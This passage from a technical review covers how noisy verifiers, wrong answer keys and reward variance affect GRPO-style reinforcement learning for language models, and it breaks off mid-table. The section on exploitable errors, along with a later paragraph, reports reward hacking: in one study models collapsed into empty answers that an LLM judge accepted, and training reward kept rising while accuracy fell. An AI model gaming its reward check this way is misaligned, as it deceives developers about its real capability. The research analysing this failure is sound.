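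Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy on the question rises or falls. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, however noisy the check. If J is 0, accuracy drifts with no systematic trend, and if J is negative, it falls towards 0%.

The speed depends on σ as well as J. With the error rates above, the model improves on a question it gets right half the time at about 70% of the speed it would with a perfect check. This falls to 56% for a question it gets right 10% of the time, because random errors add a lot of variation to rewards that would otherwise be mostly 0.

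Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of training steps, whereas the earlier calculation would require four times as many tries. Their equation describes the average update, which shrinks in proportion to J. The earlier calculation is for telling two methods apart with confidence, which also requires averaging out random variation that does not shrink with J.

To test the model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The researchers measured accuracy on 594 other problems without changing any verdicts. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

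| J | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The directions match the prediction. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers may have contributed. The training software cut these answers off and gave them a reward of 0, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

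The experiment is weaker evidence that noise doesn't change the performance a model eventually reaches. Training stopped at a preset point, when the runs with a J of 0.7 had improved by 5.8 points and the runs with a perfect check had improved by 8.0. More training might have closed that gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Are false positives worse?

At a J of 0.3, the runs with only false positives finished 1.4 points below the runs with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training. But in their equation, late learning is faster when there are no false negatives, so the runs with only false positives should have done better.

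The equation gives a more plausible explanation when applied to the start of training. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a check that makes only false negatives gives nearly every answer a 0. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.44 for a check that makes only false positives. Dividing by the smaller number makes the average update 2.3 times as large as with false positives if groups are very large, and about 1.25 times as large with the experiment's groups of eight. False positives may therefore do more harm than false negatives mainly while a model is weak.

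This is only one pair of settings. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes 25 combinations of the two error rates, but it can't settle the question because it adds errors to whole groups. With that method, swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially the same.

### Losses that J does not predict

Losses in other experiments range from almost none to very large. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped individual verdicts at random and found losses of up to 30.7 points. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave the verifier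 wrong answer keys and found steady harm.

| Experiment | Errors | J | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | 20% of whole groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | 10% of single answers | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 0.7 | 4.9 |
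| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 40% false positives, 50% false negatives | 0.1 | 30.7 |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% wrong answer keys | varies by question | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | 100% wrong answer keys | varies by question | 9.8 |

The experiments used different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. But J clearly doesn't predict the order of the losses. J was much lower in Lv's setting than in the experiment with single answers, yet the losses were about the same.

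### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* makes the cleanest comparison. Researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems, sampling answers in groups of 16 per problem and rewarding each answer for the share of three tests it passed. In one version, they reversed every test result in some of the groups. The average score late in training was 89.0% with no groups reversed, 88.4% with 20% reversed, 87.0% with 30% and 80.6% with 40%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

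Reversing a whole group changes only the sign of each advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one, so it still has the correct sign.

Flipping the verdicts on only 10% of individual answers, or 10% of individual test results, lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points. The average raw reward shrinks in the same way as before, so the difference must come from how the errors are distributed within a group. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right. Flipping the whole group leaves them with equal rewards, so every advantage is still zero. If each answer has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, there is an 81% chance that at least one looks wrong. If exactly one does, its advantage is −3.9, and training pushes hard against a correct answer. Such mistakes average out in the long run, but they make the updates more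 random and become more common as the model improves.

These comparisons had only one or two runs per setting with single-answer errors, and only 90 test problems. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, about 33 times in a typical run, so a problem with a wrong verdict on one pass would usually have a correct one on the next.

Some of the learning did not come from the tests. The training program also deducted points from answers without a proper block of code, and the researchers never flipped that penalty. Even with half of the groups flipped, the model's best score averaged 60%, up from 49% before training. Learning to finish answers in the right format may also explain part of the progress at lower error rates.

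Errors in real checkers probably fall between these two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checks in which failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, although question difficulty may explain some of that correlation.

### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key produces the same error every time the question comes up. The correct answer always fails, so the false negative rate on that question is 100%. If half of the model's wrong answers match the key, the false positive rate is 50% and J is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With wrong keys of this kind on 10% of questions, the average J is 0.85, which looks good, but training teaches the model the wrong answer to one question in ten, and more passes through the data make this worse.

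Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as wrong answer keys, so the model could match them easily. When every key was wrong, the model's average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, but its accuracy on new problems was lower. Averaged over five tests, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

Zhu and Kang dispute an earlier result by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on supposedly incorrect keys and scored within 5 points of the clean result on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original check had missed correct answers written in a different form. With these keys removed, the model scored 9.0 points below the clean result on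 MATH-500. Training on the wrong keys did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

Human errors can have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals.

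In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers drew 96 answers from the model for each selected problem and replaced the answer key with its most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all of the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems. The Qwen result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and Kang, whose model also ended up slightly better than it started when it had one try at each problem. With several tries, it solved fewer problems than before training. So a model can improve on some measures even if wrong keys prevent it from learning much of what it could have.

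### Training time, the KL penalty and clipping

El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest loss at a J of just 0.1. The average update would then be about a tenth of its normal size, so a large loss after a fixed amount of training isn't surprising. But the loss also depends heavily on the model. At a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiment when the researchers flipped 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

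The training setup can also turn slower learning into a permanent loss. If GRPO penalizes drift from the reference model (the KL penalty), training settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, this happens when

log-odds of final accuracy = log-odds of starting accuracy + J/(βσ)

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the spread of observed rewards at the end. Suppose a model starts at 50% and β is 2, a deliberately strong penalty. With a perfect check, accuracy settles at 76%. With an FP of 0.1 and an FN of 0.2, it settles at 67%, and more training doesn't help.

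Rad and colleagues found the same kind of balance point in their own model, but left the penalty out of their experiments to isolate the effect of the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also used no penalty. This resolves much of the apparent conflict about whether noise changes the final result, because the claim that it doesn't applies only to training without a penalty. The penalty probably explains less of the very large losses, because in both models a weaker penalty lets a noisy run end closer to a clean one, so a light penalty would have little effect by itself.

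El Mansouri and colleagues' main experiments also left out clipping, the limit on how far the policy moves. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points in a short test. Unstable training may therefore explain part of the original drop in accuracy, although clipping doesn't correct the wrong verdicts.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the bias from each reward:

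Corrected reward = (observed reward − FP)/J

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect check.

Correcting the rewards doesn't change the advantages in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes the FP and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore tested two alternatives. One uses the corrected rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been if the checks had been free of errors.

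If the same error rates apply to every question, the first alternative only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.43 in the example. A trainer could get the same effect by taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty to match. The scaling doesn't make any verdict more informative, since at a J of 0.1 it multiplies both the real differences and those due to chance by 10.

In the experiments, the correction usually helped. The largest gain with a real reward model was on school mathematics, where Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The researchers had estimated that this reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

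Some results suggest that the correction did more than remove noise. With artificial errors, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with a perfect check. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may have helped the model generalize, but larger steps could also explain the result. They also applied the reward formula to standard GRPO, where it should change nothing, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. If two runs of mathematically the same method can differ by almost 4 points, gains of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence.

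Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two other corrections, which Gupta and Joshi describe. The backward correction requires both error rates and becomes noisy when J is small. The forward correction requires only the false negative rate, which a trainer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier. When false negatives depended on the format of the answer, training with the forward correction gave a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

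Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on their wrong answer keys and gave it the true error rates. With half of the keys wrong, neither this correction nor four other modified training methods did consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and all of them scored at least 3.1 points below training on correct keys. On the database task, the correction again did not help consistently, and it made one model significantly worse.

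In these cases, the reward should be reversed only on the questions with wrong keys, and the overall error rate doesn't identify them. Fixing the keys did work. Corrections based on the overall rate are better suited to a verifier whose mistakes are spread fairly evenly over all questions.

### Can random rewards improve a model?

Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards are unrelated to the answer, so they have a J of 0 and shouldn't teach a model anything about mathematics. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on a 2025 mathematics competition. They describe three competing explanations.

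Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping affects the two cases differently. Suppose a model has become 1.4 times as likely to write a certain word, and clipping begins at 1.28. With an advantage of +1, the objective stays at 1.28 even if the word becomes more likely. With an advantage of −1, the objective is −1.4 and falls further as the word becomes more likely. The average of the two is −0.06, which creates a net pull back towards 1.28, whether or not the answer is right. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, including reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help Qwen with mathematics.

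A second group, Wu and colleagues, thinks the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards might therefore have helped the model recall answers without improving its reasoning.

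Chen and colleagues argue that the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains. They also find gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and link these gains to how strong the model was at the start.

The evidence of memorization is a good reason to distrust the size of the gain on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain gains in other models. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Tests newer than the model would give better evidence, with random and format-only rewards as comparisons.

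Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers with arbitrary ones, such as a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. A fixed random answer key rejects the correct answer every time and occasionally rewards a wrong one, whereas rewards drawn at random favor no answer on average.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The mathematics of J assumes that the error rates stay the same as the model learns. This assumption fails if the verifier wrongly accepts answers with some feature that the model can reliably produce. If the feature appears often enough in the model's answers and raises the average reward, training makes it more common. The false positive rate then rises, even if it was very low at first, and accuracy can stall or collapse while the reward keeps improving. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found all three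 outcomes in its title in controlled experiments, and concluded that neither J nor the overall error rate reliably predicts which one will occur. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it had started, although random errors at that rate should only have slowed its learning.

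## How much rewards vary, and when training becomes unstable

Random checking errors shrink the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers, but they can also make rewards vary more, even as the rewards carry less information. Reward variance, the spread of rewards for one prompt, drives learning when it reflects real differences between answers, but the same amount of variance from noise moves the policy at random. Too much noise can cause policy instability, meaning large or harmful swings in the model's behavior during training, including collapse into useless output.

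### Why a small spread slows training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied real differences in reward, without noise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the answers, and developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. A reward model that gives two answers 0.50 and 0.51 is as accurate on that pair as one that gives them 0 and 1.

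Training raises the average reward by moving probability from worse answers to better ones. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to the better answer raises the average by 0.1 if the scores are 0 and 1, but only by 0.001 if they are 0.50 and 0.51. When all the likely answers have nearly the same score, small changes to the policy barely affect the average reward, so the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of improvement, is close to zero. An answer with a much higher score hardly helps if the model almost never produces it.

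Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting model's answers. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A small gradient at the start wouldn't prove this by itself, because the slope might steepen quickly. They show that it can't, since the higher derivatives are small too. The result is only a lower bound, so a large variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

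To test the idea, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true human preferences. Five new reward models learned from its rankings, using different shares of answer pairs written by Pythia itself. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores squeezed closer together, with their order unchanged. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100 without adding information. The table leaves out two of the five new models:

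| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on none of Pythia's answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a less accurate reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in the true reward, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which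 the researchers built to be accurate and slow.

The benefit of a large spread can also be temporary. When training ran longer, the true reward leveled off sooner with a less accurate reward model and could fall. In another experiment, training with the public reward model that had the largest spread raised that model's own scores the most, but because the model was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise the most. A reward model can consistently score worse answers higher, and training then makes those answers more likely.

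A follow-up from the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, shows that more spread isn't always better. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer half the time and the best answer 1% of the time. Their rewards are 0.5 and 1, and all other answers get 0, so the average is 0.26. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, the raw score behind each answer's probability changes at a rate of

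probability × (reward − average reward)

The mediocre answer's raw score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, so the mediocre answer's lead grows. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, its raw score falls and the best answer's rises. This error cuts the reward variance from 0.067 to 0.010, but it helps the model find the best answer.

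### When the spread is mostly luck

A reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so all the variance in Razin and colleagues' theorem comes from differences between answers. Adding a coin flip to each score would increase the measured variance but leave the objective just as flat, because the average gradient depends only on each answer's average reward.

*p1* (2026) trains a model to write system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model, and scores each prompt by whether a sampled response is right. Rewards vary partly because the prompts differ and partly because responses to the same prompt vary by chance. Differences between prompts accounted for more of the variance on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while chance accounted for more on AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on the 2024 AIME questions as a set brought no improvement.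 When the researchers trained on ten AIME questions one at a time, the gains were larger on questions with more variance due to the prompts. Total variance would have been a poor guide to which questions were useful for training.

Noise also makes it harder to tell whether an answer is above or below average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates the chance that an answer's advantage has the correct sign when a judge's scores contain bell-curve noise. For an answer one standard deviation from the true mean of a group of eight, the chance is 86% if the noise is as large as the real differences, 70% if it is twice as large, and 54% if it is ten times as large. Enlarging the group doesn't help, because it improves the estimate of the average but doesn't reduce the noise in the answer's own score.

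### What makes an update noisy

The training program estimates the gradient from a sample of prompts and answers. With B prompts and G answers to each, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/G) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × (rᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ is the reward for answer j to prompt i, bᵢⱼ is the baseline, and sᵢⱼ is the change in the model's parameters that raises that answer's probability fastest. This version doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, a step that biases forecasts of random outcomes.

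The baseline matters because large values of r − b make the estimate jump around even when they carry no information. For any fixed baseline,

average of (r − b)² = (average reward − b)² + real variance + noise variance

If a model is right 90% of the time and the check is perfect, this average is 0.9 with no baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9. A perfect baseline removes the first term on the right but does not reduce the noise variance.

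For RLOO, which takes its baseline from the other answers in the group, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the expected squared error of the gradient as

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

The three terms come from different sources:

- c₁ measures how much the gradient differs from one prompt to another.
- c₂ measures the variation due to which answers the model happens to draw.
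- c₃ reflects the error in a baseline estimated from only a few answers.

Their formula assumes that each answer has a fixed reward, but it extends easily to noisy rewards. Suppose each reward contains independent noise with variance w, and S is the average squared length of s. The noise then adds S × w to both c₂ and c₃, which increases the total error by S × w/(B(G − 1)). If all the answers to a prompt share one random outcome, as forecasts of the same election do, the noise adds to c₁ instead.

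For a fixed number of answers, larger groups mean fewer prompts. The table uses invented values, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 50, and noise that adds 100 to each of the last two. It shows the squared error multiplied by the total number of answers, 512:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Error without noise | Error with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 256 | 102 | 302 |
| 8 | 64 | 65 | 179 |
| 16 | 32 | 69 | 176 |
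| 64 | 8 | 115 | 216 |

The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁), which is about 8 without noise and 13 with it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that this size depends on the data and the model but not on the training budget.

In practice, group size seems to matter less than these numbers suggest. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several fixed group sizes. The model's average accuracy on ten tests was 40.8% with groups of 4, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. Adjusting the group size during training gave 45.1%. The formula can't explain why groups of 32 did worse than groups of 16 or 64, so differences of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. The adaptive method's lead of 0.7 points over the best fixed size is weak evidence on its own that adapting helps, although the method also did well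 on several other tasks.

### Eight right answers and one mistake

If every answer in a group has the same reward, each one equals the baseline and the group contributes no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show this with an exact formula for right-or-wrong rewards. When k of G answers are right, the GRPO update is

√(k(G − k))/G × (average s of right answers − average s of wrong answers)

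The multiplier is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers in a group are correct, and the update is zero when all are correct or all are wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of a zero update from a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.95. For 215,608 mathematics problems with published success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

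A single checking error can make one of these silent groups produce a misleading update. Suppose all eight answers are right and equally good, but the check rejects one. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the rejected answer has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. The multiplier in the formula is 0.33, or two-thirds of its maximum, even though the answers don't differ in quality.

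Such false pushes average out over many groups, but each one still moves the policy. After n updates, a consistent useful push has moved the policy n times as far as it does in one update, while random pushes have typically moved it about √n times as far. A useful push one-tenth the size of the random ones therefore needs about 100 updates to match the random drift.

Scores on a finer scale have the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight answers in which seven have equal scores and one scores slightly higher. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference in scores is. (These values differ slightly from those above because the paper uses the sample standard deviation.) Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead would keep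 small differences small.

Even when the check is correct, it can reward a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that if only one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.87, even if the model guessed. They propose giving every right answer the same advantage, c, and scaling the penalty on wrong answers to balance the total. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics tests, against 34.2% with GRPO. Their formula limits the reward for a lucky guess, but it can harshly penalize a right answer that the check rejects. In the example with one false rejection, the rejected answer would get −7c, compared with −c in an evenly split group.

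### Ways to damp the noise

A better baseline reduces noise without requiring more answers from the model. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a small statistical model predicts the expected reward from the language model's internal activity. This method, called POISE, needs only two answers per prompt, so each batch can include more prompts. Choi and colleagues compared it with RLOO, also with two answers per prompt, and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, with eight. All methods had the same computing budget, and the table shows average scores on 17 benchmarks:

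| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE gains about 1.6 points over RLOO on both models, and this comparison isolates the effect of the baseline. On Qwen3-4B, POISE also had a lower estimated gradient variance than DAPO throughout training, and DAPO's drifted upward. These tasks had automatic right-or-wrong checks, so the results mainly concern noise from sampling prompts and answers. Even a perfect baseline wouldn't remove noise from the checks, as the formula for (r − b)² shows.

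Choi and colleagues prove that one answer per prompt gives the lowest variance when a baseline is already available. This need not contradict Gong and colleagues' case for larger groups, since they have to estimate the baseline from the group. PPO's second model roughly doubles the cost of training. A lightweight predictor can bias the update if it uses information from the answer being evaluated, so POISE uses two answers per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other. A one-answer version without this separation scored 40.7 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 50.1 for the full method and 49.3 for PPO.

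Larger batches reduce independent noise of every kind, but halving the noise's typical size takes four times as many answers. If the total number of answers is fixed, larger batches also mean fewer updates.

Smaller steps reduce random drift much as larger batches do. Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates moves the policy just as far in the useful direction but shrinks the drift by a factor of √2, the same reduction as doubling the batch. The trade-off is the same as with a low learning rate in the tracking experiments.

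Clipping gives only limited protection against wrong rewards. It typically takes effect once a word has become about 20% more or less likely than when the model wrote the answer. Wang, Basu and colleagues note that it limits this change in probability, not the advantage. The first update on a batch starts with no change in probability, so the falsely rejected answer's advantage of −2.65 applies in full. Clipping limits the damage only when the program reuses the same batch for several updates, and the next batch can push the model in the same wrong direction again.

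A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents random drift from building up indefinitely, but it can also lower final accuracy when the check is noisy.

DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, so these silent groups don't take up space in the batch. If 44% of groups are silent, the program has to generate about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds. Discarding silent groups doesn't protect against checking errors, because if the checker wrongly rejects one answer in a group where every answer is correct, the rewards are no longer equal and the group stays in the batch.

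### Instability that does not come from noisy rewards

Training can also fail because rewards vary too little. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe "template collapse" in models that act over several turns, where the model's reasoning still looks varied but hardly depends on the problem. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the part of the gradient due to rewards grew with the variance, while the part due to the penalty for leaving the starting model and a bonus for varied output stayed constant. On prompts with low variance, the penalty and bonus therefore dominated, and they push the model in ways unrelated to the particular problem.

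Their remedy, training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. But it could backfire when outcomes are random. If a question has two possible answers that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, luck accounts for 99% of the reward variance, yet a filter based on total variance would rank the question near the top.

Reward errors that the model can exploit cause another kind of collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model judged mathematics answers as right or wrong. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the trained model settled into these within about 170 steps. Larger batches wouldn't prevent this, since they would only estimate the effect of the judge's mistaken rewards more precisely.

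Software can also destabilize training even when every reward is correct. Developers often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the model, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text because they round numbers differently. If the probabilities differ by 0.1% per word, always in the same direction, the difference compounds to a factor of 7.4 over 2,000 words, and the training program gives some answers the wrong weight. Scoring the answers more accurately wouldn't fix this error, but developers can detect it by comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same text before the first update.

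## Giving language models more than a single outcome

Better baselines and larger batches reduce the noise in training, but they don't give a model more information about the question it answered. In the human experiments, information about the task usually helped more than outcomes did. Researchers have also tried giving language models richer feedback, including estimated probabilities, written criticism and scores for the individual steps of an answer.

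These methods parallel task information only in structure. The papers on training justify them on other grounds, mainly that a single reward carries little information. Some of the papers below, however, compare models with people directly on the same kind of task.

### Replacing the result with a probability

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a result recorded as 1 or 0 has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Scoring the forecast against 0.7 instead removes this variance, because the target is the same whatever happens.

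With a Brier penalty, the push on a forecast p is 2 × (target − p). Consider a model that forecasts 50% for an event with a 70% chance of happening. If the target is the outcome, the push is +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the target is 0.7, the push is 0.4 every time.

The trainer has to estimate the 0.7, though. If the estimate is 0.6, the model learns to forecast 60%, and more training on that target won't correct the error. The squared error of that target is 0.1² = 0.01, which equals the variance of an average of 21 outcomes (0.21/21). A target that is off by 10 points is therefore far more accurate than one outcome, but less accurate than the average of 100 outcomes of equally likely events. Errors in the estimates are damaging when similar events share them, because random errors average out.

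Bereket and Leskovec object that probability targets require good estimates before training starts, and that these may be unavailable or depend on the model that produced them. They also argue that the estimates limit the trained model's chance to learn anything more precise.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) compared the two kinds of target using mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received a higher reward the closer it came to the correct answer. In another, the correct answer was used as the percentage chance that the target would be 100 rather than 0. A third version rewarded only the format. After training on 512 problems, the model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time with the true targets, 65% with the random targets and 67.5% with the format reward.

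Levy concludes that the random results were usually harmful. The evidence is weak, since random results and no results differ by only one standard deviation across runs. True targets and random results differ by four, but luck in the results may not explain all of that gap, because Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Levy wrote in October 2026 that this division weakens the thesis's findings on outcomes. If the right answer is 60 and the model's answers cluster there, the division pulls them towards about 69, which this test would count as wrong.

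Jenane and colleagues estimated the probability that a model's answer was wrong. They drew several answers to each trivia question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted this spread into a probability of error using a curve fitted to right-or-wrong results on separate questions. The curve has only two parameters, so each estimate draws on many outcomes. The estimate then served as a training target, and the reward fell as the model's stated uncertainty moved away from it. This kind of penalty encourages overconfidence when the target is 0 or 1, but not when the target is already the right probability.

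This method halved the calibration error on trivia compared with a Brier reward. On school mathematics, which was not in the training, the error was 3.15% with estimated probabilities. With the Brier reward it was 33.28%, no better than before training. But the Brier version was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on trivia (83.4% against 81.5%), so the estimated probabilities mainly improved the scale of the model's confidence. Both versions used GRPO with normalised rewards, which may have put the Brier version at a disadvantage. The targets can also be systematically wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the spread is small, so its target is a low probability of error.

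Market prices are another source of estimates. Levy trained models on 512 Polymarket questions, using the current price as the target. The smallest model's average logarithmic penalty, measured against the prices, fell from 1.66 to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, scored 0.62. This penalty measures agreement with the market, so the drop doesn't show that the model forecast events better. Levy didn't compare this method with training on the outcomes of the same questions. In a separate attempt with resolved questions, the models learned to answer 50% to everything, although outcome training has worked in larger experiments.

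*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that learns only from market prices will find it hard to beat them, and recommends using prices alongside outcomes. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) does this for company takeovers by blending the outcome with the market's estimate from a week after the forecast. The estimate's weight is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears its end. For an event with a 70% probability, the initial blend cuts the variance of the training target from 0.21 to 0.7² × 0.21 ≈ 0.10, and passes on only 30% of any error in the market's estimate.

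### Learning from an ideal learner's guesses

The closest counterpart to task information may be an experiment in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to the same simulated user, then sees which one the user wanted. To do well, the model has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

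The researchers trained each model by having it imitate example conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, a program that applied Bayes' rule to all 624 possible users recommended its best guess. This program was right only 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The table shows the models' accuracy after five rounds:

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
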